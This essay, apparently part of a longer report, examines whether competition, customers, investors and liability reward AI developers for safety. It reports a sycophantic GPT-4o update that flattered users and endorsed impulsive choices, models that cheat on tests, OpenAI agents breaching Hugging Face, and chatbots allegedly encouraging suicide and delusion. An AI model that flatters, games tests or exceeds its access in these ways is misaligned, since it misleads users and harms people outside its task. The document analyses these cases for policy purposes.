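In April 2026, Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, questioned in *An easy coordination problem?* whether cooperation was as difficult as people assumed. She observed that the people supposedly powerless to stop the race included Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity. She doubted that a pause would fail if they talked and decided they wanted one. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. She also asked whether the obstacle with China's leader was really that they couldn't contact him or had nothing he wanted.

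September's events support part of Grace's argument. Three rival executives publicly agreed with one essay within a day, which suggests that nobody had tried very hard to get such agreement before. Talking may even be enough if the companies are in a stag hunt, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Grace thinks these executives could work out how to check and enforce an agreement, but that is much harder than agreeing to have one.

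The executives may also have less freedom than she supposes. They depend on investors or a parent company for computing power, and those backers are paying for progress. Stuart Russell worries that investors would remove a chief executive who paused alone. That would matter less if every major company paused, though investors might still object to lower profits.

Cooperation is also harder with more parties. Suppose the four executives and China's leader must all keep an agreement, and one defector is enough to restart the race. If each thinks every other party has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four others will do so is 66%, just above the trust threshold of 60% in the earlier example. At 80% each, the chance falls to 41%.

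The usual objection is the difficulty of reaching an agreement with China. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among the common reasons for doubt, along with the fear that criticism will discourage the most careful companies and let reckless ones develop the technology first. In the 2025 exchange, Shulman argued that a slowdown by the United States alone would narrow its lead and leave less time for safety work when it mattered most. Another commenter, Larks, thought the other country might instead gain such a large lead that it could take more care, or might feel less hurried and pause as well. It might also slow down if it had been copying the leader's models and had nothing left to copy. Shulman saw some truth in this last possibility but still expected the gap to close. He supported restraint by governments if they could bind one another to it.

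### Antitrust law and new entrants

Even companies that want to cooperate may break the law by doing so. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. In June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Holland & Knight sees the same risk because a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation.

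Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani, they argue that a joint slowdown makes a subscription worth less than it would be under competition. They object to the companies deciding together to slow down, but not to a company doing so on its own for safety. Their lead lawyer thinks it is dangerous to leave AI safety to private agreements between powerful, profit-seeking firms.

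Askell and colleagues' distinction between a price war and a safety race answers this objection in principle, but courts may not accept that distinction. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members, although the association argued that bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work.

Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of technical agreements between rivals. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, recalls that in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, even though they had the technology. AI companies that set a common safety standard could likewise discourage one another from exceeding it.

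In theory, companies in the 2019 game can cooperate without an agreement. Each company only has to expect the others to be careful and then make its own decision, which even the California plaintiffs accept. But Askell and colleagues recommend public commitments as a way to build trust, and the lawsuit cites an exchange of public statements as evidence of a conspiracy. Legal risk can therefore make trust harder to build and cooperation less rewarding. In the earlier example, if the threat of lawsuits reduced the payoff from joint testing from 8 to 7, the trust threshold would rise from 60% to 75%. If it reduced the payoff to 6, even a company certain that its rival would cooperate would be indifferent between testing and rushing.

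Governments could remove much of this antitrust risk. A law that required every developer to run the same tests would make a private agreement unnecessary. Amodei suggested that the US government mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin. The existing law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. The companies face less risk when each decides on its own to admit outside evaluators than when they agree on how fast to build new models.

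Others oppose any exemption for the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they too propose a way to structure safety talks. Loupia reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has accused the companies of acting like a cartel. Loupia also raises the possibility of harm to new entrants. A start-up can't spread the cost of audits over billions of dollars in sales the way an established developer can.

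Anthropic's proposed rules would reduce this problem by exempting small firms. The Decoder reports that they would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and pass a financial threshold, such as generating over $500 million from AI. A start-up could grow for years without meeting either condition, but it would face the full cost of compliance when it began to challenge the leaders. Keeping it out might make a race less dangerous, since in most race models, risk rises with the number of firms. In exchange, customers would face higher prices and less choice, and the established companies would keep the profits.

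### How long a lead lasts

Askell and colleagues assume that coming first is worth more than coming second, but the industry's short history gives some reason to doubt that a lead lasts. Google invented key technologies behind modern AI, yet OpenAI surprised it by turning them into a popular product, as Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* recounts. Musk's xAI built two huge data centers in record time, but it couldn't make full use of them and is handing one to Anthropic. Customers aren't very loyal either, and many can switch to a cheaper model of similar quality by changing one software setting, as *Unit economics vs. the singularity* notes.

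However, a short lead doesn't necessarily make delay less expensive. Suppose a new model earns $100 million a month until rivals match it six months later. If its developer spends two more months on testing and the rivals don't, it loses two of its six profitable months, or a third of its income from the model. With a three-year lead, the same delay would cost only about 6% of the income. If the rivals also take two more months, the developer keeps its full lead and earns the same income later. Developers can therefore face a collective action problem even when nobody stays ahead for long.

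Short leads also make cooperation easier by giving companies repeated contests. But future competition may not resemble the history of chatbots if AI systems begin to do most of the research on their successors. A small lead could then grow with each generation, and a single release could decide the race.

### Disagreement about the risk

The 2019 analysis assumes that companies would all prefer to be careful together. Barnett's explanation of the race casts doubt on that, because a company that sees little danger may prefer that everyone go fast. Suppose joint testing would cost each company 3 in delayed income, and a disaster would cost it 100. A company that expects testing to lower the risk by five percentage points would expect to gain 2 overall, while one that expects a reduction of only one point would expect to lose 2. The second company would refuse to test even if it trusted its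 rivals completely.

Shulman argued that such disagreement makes things worse, because the least worried companies set a level of risk that all the others have to compete with. Barnett replied that this matters only if going ahead is a mistake. He added that if many people can veto a project, the most pessimistic of them can block something good.

Both problems seem to exist. Anthropic and OpenAI say they would like a collective slowdown but can't slow alone, the situation Askell and colleagues describe. Zuckerberg apparently sees less need for one. President Trump, whose government would have to enforce any American limits, has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware. Promises of good behavior from rivals won't persuade people who think there is little to fear. Evidence might persuade them, as the Hugging Face break-in seems to have persuaded Altman.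 Worried companies therefore have a reason to publish what goes wrong in their own systems, although they may lose customers by doing so.

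## Whether customers and investors recognise and reward safer developers

A developer gains customers by being careful only if buyers can tell it from a careless one and prefer it. Several outside organisations now rate developers on safety, which gives buyers some information. There is much less evidence that buyers pay for safety, and most of that evidence concerns measures that protect the buyers themselves.

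### What the ratings measure

The best-known overall rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in areas including risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and plans for controlling systems more capable than people. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans for controlling very powerful systems.

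The experts relied heavily on what companies publish and how they answered a questionnaire, so the grades describe policies better than results. About seven months after OpenAI tied for the highest letter grade, a C+, its agents broke into Hugging Face. A customer couldn't have used the grade to predict this accident. The accident doesn't make the grade wrong, since a C+ is a mediocre grade and a company with worse policies might have had more accidents.

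Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators of disclosure, such as whether they reveal where their training data came from and how people use their models. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, partly because the 2025 edition used harder criteria and added secretive companies. A developer can score well by openly describing a dangerous system, so the index measures how much buyers can find out about a model, not how safe it is.

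Direct tests of models, such as Gray Swan's tracker and FAR.AI's leaderboard, come closer to what a buyer needs. They can show that one model cheats on half its tasks and another almost never does. But buyers can learn little about rare failures from these tests, and even less from their own experience.

Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs a customer $10 million. The other half are careless and have a 3% chance. A customer who can't tell them apart expects to lose $200,000 a year with any of them. After a year without a failure, the probability that a given developer is careful rises only to

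0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 50.5%,

which lowers the customer's expected loss by about $1,000. After a failure, the probability drops to 25% and the expected loss rises by $50,000. A perfectly reliable rating would be worth much more to a careful developer than a clean record, because a customer would pay up to $100,000 a year extra for a developer it knew to be careful.

Customers who reason this way barely reward a developer for a year without incidents but react sharply to a public failure. These amounts also apply only if the customer bears the whole loss. If other people bear nine tenths of it, each amount falls by nine tenths.

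### What business customers ask for

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) also reports Dario Amodei's argument that safety helps Anthropic sell to businesses. Surveys of corporate buyers partly support his argument. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability as reasons for choosing a model. To a chief information officer, though, security mostly means keeping the company's own data from leaking.

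Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo concluded that buyers switched for better performance more than for lower prices. If customers change supplier this rarely, a developer that disappoints them on safety may lose them only slowly.

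Both surveys have small samples, and the firms that ran them have a financial interest in AI companies. Neither survey included a question about how much more customers would pay for a safer model, and a buyer who ranks security highly might still refuse to pay 5% extra.

Ratings could have a large effect if big customers required a minimum grade from the developers they buy from, as some investment funds require a minimum credit rating for the bonds they hold. There is little public evidence that large customers use the Future of Life Institute's grades or Stanford's scores in this way. Without such requirements, a developer with a poor grade mainly suffers bad publicity.

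The demand for data security can also conflict with other kinds of safety. To detect criminals who use its models, a developer has to examine what users do and keep some records, but many businesses want their supplier to keep none. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions data retention problems with Anthropic's Fable model when explaining the company's weaker sales growth in the third quarter of 2026.

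### Paying to protect other people

Experiments can separate what people say they value from what they will pay for. In one common design, participants choose repeatedly between products that differ in price, features and safety. Researchers then calculate how large a discount would attract as many buyers as a safety label does. If a label attracts as many buyers as a $15 discount, it is worth $15 to the average participant.

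Shane Johnson and colleagues used this design in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay* (2020). About 3,000 people in Britain chose between internet-connected devices such as security cameras and televisions. Participants preferred devices with a security label and were willing to pay more for them. However, the choices were hypothetical, and people tend to overstate what they would pay in such studies. The label also concerned protection for the buyer, so the result supports only the claim that people will pay for their own safety.

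A field experiment on coffee gives a better idea of what people will pay to help strangers, in this case farmers. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira (2015) put Fair Trade labels on two bulk coffees in 26 American grocery stores and a neutral label on the same coffees at other times. The Fair Trade labels raised sales by almost 10%. When the stores also raised the prices of the Fair Trade-labelled coffees, sales of the more expensive one held steady after an 8% increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase.

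AI developers would probably find it harder to benefit from this kind of demand. The shoppers saw the label when they chose, and the coffee tasted the same with or without it. But many people use AI inside another company's software and may not know who built the model. A purchasing manager also has to justify spending the company's money on protecting people who aren't its customers. Neither experiment involved AI, and there is still little evidence that anyone pays more for a model because it is harder to misuse against others.

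### When buyers prefer the less safe product

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. It praised bad ideas, endorsed angry or impulsive decisions and agreed with people who seemed to be losing touch with reality. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new signal weakened another that had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it relied on the favorable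 results and released the model.

The episode shows demand making a product less safe. Users rewarded flattering answers, and OpenAI trained the model on those rewards. After public complaints, OpenAI withdrew the update within days, because flattery that extreme was embarrassing and easy to demonstrate with a screenshot. A milder version might have remained in use much longer.

Experiments suggest that users commonly prefer flattering models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. People who talked to a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated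 its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The other person in the conflict bears part of the harm but has no say in which model the user picks.

Customers who missed GPT-4o's warmth also objected strongly after OpenAI replaced it in August 2025 with GPT-5, which the company had trained to flatter less. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. When it removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the demand, since most users had no paid subscription and couldn't choose the model. Still, a fairly small group of devoted customers had been enough to reverse a product decision. Not all of them wanted flattery, because people also liked GPT-4o's writing style and were used to it.

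Anthropic had a milder version of this problem with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, even though the model scored well in the company's own alignment audit. According to thezvi, people disliked that model and the two Opus versions before it, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter. Nobody has shown that customers disliked Opus 5 because it was better aligned, but its good alignment score evidently didn't make up for whatever they disliked.

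### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's revenue

If customers punish visible failures, OpenAI should have lost business after its agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach received wide coverage, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, so most of the third quarter came after the disclosure.

OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half from the second quarter to the third, reaching $10 billion, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg report. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion. The number of paying ChatGPT customers rose slightly, to about 100 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

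| | Before the breach | After the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | about $6.7 billion (April–June) | $10 billion (July–September) |
| Quarterly operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Paying ChatGPT customers | slightly under 100 million | about 100 million |
| Company valuation | $852 billion (March) | $1.25 trillion (target in November) |

These figures come from unnamed sources. Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with a call OpenAI held with investors on 10 November, and OpenAI declined to comment. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, which reported the number first, also cites a person familiar with the matter.

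Growth also doesn't show what revenue would have been without the breach. If OpenAI's revenue would have grown by 60%, it would have reached $10.7 billion, and the breach cost the company $0.7 billion in three months. If revenue would have doubled, the breach cost $3.3 billion. The reported figures are consistent with either loss, or with none.

Comparing OpenAI with a competitor is one way to estimate the missing number. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the same quarter, almost the same rate as OpenAI's. In the previous quarter, Anthropic's revenue had grown by more than 140%, while OpenAI went through what The Information calls a period of slower growth. OpenAI therefore grew faster relative to its main rival after the breach than before it, the opposite of what we would expect if many customers had left.

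The comparison is rough because the breach could have affected Anthropic too. If customers worth $0.5 billion a quarter had left OpenAI for Anthropic, then without that move OpenAI would have grown by about 58% and Anthropic by about 43%. The breach would have nearly closed that gap of 15 percentage points, and its effect would not have been visible from the final growth rates alone. Customers who became nervous about AI agents in general might instead have bought less from both companies.

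Other changes in the quarter could have hidden a sizeable loss. Bloomberg attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that help customers automate their work. Safety isn't on that list, as either a help or an obstacle. Many companies also buy AI under contracts they can't end immediately, so some of the damage would appear only at renewal.

OpenAI's revenue did stop growing later in the year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Annualised revenue (the current pace of sales projected over a full year) was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's own projections. EconoTimes names no source for these figures. A delayed reaction to the breach could partly explain the stall. But OpenAI also paused some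 of its work for safety reasons that autumn, and Anthropic released the popular Opus 5.5 in late September, so it is impossible to say how much of the stall came from lost trust.

Some of the apparent decline in OpenAI's revenue comes from a change in accounting. An earlier report put its recurring revenue near $70 billion, but Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, says this was revised to $50 billion partly because of different accounting treatment. The drop of more than a quarter between the two figures therefore overstates any business OpenAI lost in the autumn.

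The valuation is equally hard to interpret. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. By the end of November, according to EconoTimes, it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors who knew about the breach were therefore discussing a price almost 50% higher than in March, though about a tenth below OpenAI's September target. If the breach reduced OpenAI's value, other news increased it by more. The November figure was also only a target, not the price of a completed sale.

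A company growing this fast can afford even a serious failure. If a breach permanently cost OpenAI 5% of its revenue, growth at the third quarter's rate would bring revenue back to its previous level in about eleven days. The company would still take in $500 million a quarter less than it could have, which is a good reason to prevent the next breach, but its managers would never see quarterly sales fall.

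### Contracts, subscribers and share prices

Individual buyers have sometimes reacted to a developer's conduct, though not always in favor of the more careful developer. In the largest known case, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had rejected a condition that the military could use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

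The customer left because of those restrictions, which would mostly have protected other people. Daniela Amodei's remark that nobody asks for a less safe product is true of software that leaks the buyer's data, but not of cases where the buyer sees a safeguard as a limit on what the buyer can do.

The direct loss was small. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic won in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million, about 0.6% of what the company earned in the first nine months of 2026. The indirect loss could be larger, since Anthropic warns investors that the dispute may lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to ask for extra protection in their contracts.

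Some consumers took Anthropic's side. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the president's order. The app-data firm Sensor Tower estimated that American users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on the following day as on the day before, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps. This shows that some people will switch supplier over a developer's conduct toward others. They gave up almost nothing by switching, however, and ChatGPT still had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began, but strong sales of its coding tools probably explain most of the growth.

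Government buyers have been forgiving of a chatbot's offensive behavior. In July 2025, xAI's Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. Less than a week later, the Pentagon announced a contract of up to $200 million with xAI, alongside similar ones with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. WIRED reported that the General Services Administration (GSA) dropped xAI from a planned deal after the posts. By late September, the GSA had signed a deal offering Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents.

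Share prices could in principle give a faster measure of what a failure costs. Economists use event studies, which compare a company's return on the day of some news with the return it would normally have had given the rest of the market:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return).

Here *α* is the company's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and *β* measures how strongly its shares follow the market. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot contained a factual error about a space telescope. Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell nearly 8% that day, while the Nasdaq index fell a little under 2%. With *α* near 0 and *β* near 1, the abnormal return was about −6%. The total drop removed roughly $100 billion from the company's value.

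The fall in Alphabet's market value was far larger than any sales Google could have lost over a wrong answer about a telescope. Investors were probably reacting to signs that Google had fallen behind Microsoft, which had presented its own AI search engine the day before. Companies may therefore have learned from the fall to move faster as much as to check their facts.

A single case can't separate these explanations, and until recently none of the companies of most interest had a share price. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders learn its value only from funding rounds, which are often months apart. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. If its models cause a serious incident, the share price will show investors' reaction within minutes, although that reaction will still include their guesses about regulation and lawsuits.

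### Safety in Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe its business and the risks to investors in a prospectus. Because misleading investors carries legal penalties, companies write a prospectus more carefully than they speak in interviews. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so Anthropic's prospectus is the main source on how a frontier developer with a reputation for safety describes its commercial value.

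Anthropic presents safety as an asset. In a draft IPO filing that Reuters saw in September, it says that building reliable, trustworthy and secure systems is a shared responsibility and that "the market will reward it" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). In the same draft, it calls the returns on safety investment unclear, describes safety work as resource-intensive and says it must divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. Anthropic didn't disclose how much it spends on safety research, so investors can't compare the cost with any benefit.

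Anthropic also told investors that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. If so, delaying a release for safety testing would clearly lose sales, while Anthropic only believes that the market will reward it. The uncertainty about returns may be partly routine caution, since Anthropic's lawyers have reason to emphasise anything that could go wrong. Even so, this is a weaker claim about the rewards for safety than Anthropic's executives usually make.

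The public version of Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including the possibility that advanced AI could threaten human existence. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the finance professor Jay Ritter, who notes that companies going public commonly list many risks. The length is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its products are. Readers can learn more from its warnings about specific failures, such as models taking harmful actions without human involvement or improving faster than the company can test and safeguard them.

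Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did no harm. The warning, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, bears directly on whether the market rewards individual developers for being careful.

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion in lost sales across four equally large developers. If customers blame only the company responsible, it loses all $10 billion. If they can't tell the companies apart, it loses $2.5 billion and its three rivals lose the other $7.5 billion. A precaution that costs $4 million and lowers the probability of the accident by a tenth of a percentage point would save the responsible company an expected $10 million in the first case but only $2.5 million in the second. The company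 would therefore take the precaution only if customers could tell who was responsible. Better ratings would help customers do that, even if no one would pay more for a safer product.

All of these risk factors concern the value of Anthropic's shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them. The law doesn't require one. Investors who read the existing filing learn about harm to outsiders mainly where it could hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

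### What investors paid for

Investors can see from Anthropic's unusual ownership structure that profit may not come first. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters.

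Anthropic's legal duty to consider other people's interests at least didn't prevent the largest share offering on record. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set eight days earlier. Trading opened 34% above the sale price.

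It is unclear whether investors valued that duty. Before the listing, PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0, which could fall to as little as 5.5 depending on the details in the prospectus. The open questions were who would control the company and whether the trust would keep its role. Both matter for safety, but investors also care about them because they affect who can overrule the shareholders.

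Buyers may also have judged that the structure would cost them little. thezvi reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety and as making clear that it won't slow its development alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei made a stronger promise on the day of the listing. He said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how that promise could become expensive. If OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot while Anthropic waited, analysts might decide that Anthropic was slow and too safe, even if it had made the right decision.

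If investors paid extra for safety, one might expect them to pay more for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for each dollar of OpenAI's. At the offer price, including shares promised to employees, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its third-quarter revenue projected over a year. OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion is 31 times its revenue on the same basis. At the price where trading opened, Anthropic's multiple rises to about 30, nearly equal to OpenAI's.

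The comparison understates Anthropic's multiple, which would be higher if Anthropic counted revenue as OpenAI does. *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian report on the two companies' results, explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. The companies also differ in their growth, losses and spending commitments. OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the quarter, while Anthropic nearly broke even. That difference alone should make Anthropic's revenue more valuable. Even so, investors don't appear to have paid much of a premium for its reputation for safety.

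## Whether liability and insurance make developers pay for harm

People who never buy from a developer depend mainly on lawsuits to make it pay for harming them. How strongly lawsuits encourage a developer to take care depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for and whether it has the money.

### How harm becomes a cost

In the United States, a victim usually has to prove that the developer was negligent, meaning it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused the harm. In a product liability case, the victim has to show that the product was defective. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the product or activity caused the harm, however careful the company was.

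A strictly liable developer pays for all the harm it causes, so it takes every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Under a negligence rule, a developer that meets the court's standard pays nothing, so how careful it is depends on that standard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that courts tend to compare a company with the best practice in its industry. If competition leads every developer to cut its testing from eight weeks to two, the legal standard can fall too, because a victim will struggle to prove that two weeks was careless.

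Every obstacle to making a developer pay for harm reduces the share it bears. Suppose half of all victims sue, half of those can prove that the system caused their harm, and courts put half the blame on whoever was using it. The developer then pays for an eighth of the harm. In the earlier example of a developer that bears only part of the harm, it would then spend about $2.5 million on safety, when $9 million would be best for society.

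Causation is hard to prove because nobody can fully explain why a neural network produced a particular answer. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* reports that many legal scholars therefore favor strict liability for companies that sell AI, but objects that these scholars overlook how much this would raise the cost of compensating victims through insurance. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that courts should treat building powerful systems that nobody understands as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for foreseeable harms.

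Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School prefers negligence liability for general-purpose models because it better accounts for benefits to outsiders. A model that helps researchers find a cure benefits patients who never pay the developer, so a developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused might hold back a system that does more good than harm.

Some harms are too diffuse for courts to address under any liability rule. If AI products cause 100 million people to lose $5 each, the total loss is $500 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $5. Victims may also be unable to tell which of several companies harmed them.

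A criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers is more obviously to blame than the model's developer, but victims may never find the criminal, or the criminal may have no money. Many legal scholars think the developer can usually prevent accidents more cheaply than the user can, which is an argument for making the developer pay.

### The chatbot suits

The best-known injury suits against AI developers concern chatbots and suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including product liability claims over the app's design. In January 2026, the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle her suit and four others (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms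 were not immediately available. Because the cases were settled, other developers didn't learn from them what the law requires.

The suits may still have changed what companies do. Character.AI stopped allowing open-ended conversations with users under 18 in autumn 2025, while it was defending suits. OpenAI introduced parental controls after the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued it the same year. Both companies were also getting bad publicity, and California passed new chatbot laws, so the suits weren't the only pressure on them. But the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) notes that the suits had drawn lawmakers' attention to the problem.

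In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued in federal court. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the son's case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling decided only that the two suits could proceed at the same time. The mother's case matters more for market incentives because it could show whether a developer owes anything to people its customers hurt.

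*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Many of the accusations resemble those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media. State suits can partly solve the problem of diffuse harm, since a state can often seek penalties under consumer protection law without proving what each person lost.

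Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints against OpenAI the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and users, brought three of them. In one of the three, the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that ChatGPT alerted nobody in the 23 days between his asking about suicide and his death. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they want the court to restrict children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe for them. Such an order could cost OpenAI more than any damages to one family.

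The largest known payment by a frontier developer settled a copyright case unrelated to safety. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. These victims had a comparatively easy case because the books were identifiable and copyright law sets damages for each work. The sum is less than 5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a company of this size can afford even a record settlement.

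### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, illustrates the limit of liability with a cyberattack. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes his example. A criminal uses an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, at a time when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Even if the victims took the whole company, they would recover at most

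800 / 5,000 = 16%

of their losses. The other $4.2 trillion would remain with them. Such a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for the harm it causes and so isn't deterred by the part it can't pay. If all harm were of this kind, the firm in the earlier example would spend $3 million on safety instead of $9 million.

Even 16% is optimistic, because Anthropic's value rests mostly on future sales, and many of those would disappear after such an attack. Baker assumes that the company would go bankrupt at $400 billion of damages, which makes its share of the damages 8%. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, as he also assumes, the expected harm to society is $500 million, but the company's expected loss is only $40 million.

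His figures fit a curve on which every $20 million of safety spending makes the disaster ten times less likely. If the company spends *s* million dollars, its total cost in millions is

*s* + 40 × 10^(−*s*/20).

This is lowest at *s* = 13.3, where the second term equals 20/ln 10, or about 8.7. For society, the 40 becomes 500 and the best spending is 35.2.

| | Safety spending ($m) | Expected harm left ($m) | Total cost to society ($m) |
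|---|---|---|---|
| What the company chooses | 13.3 | 109 | 122 |
| What is best for society | 35.2 | 8.7 | 44 |

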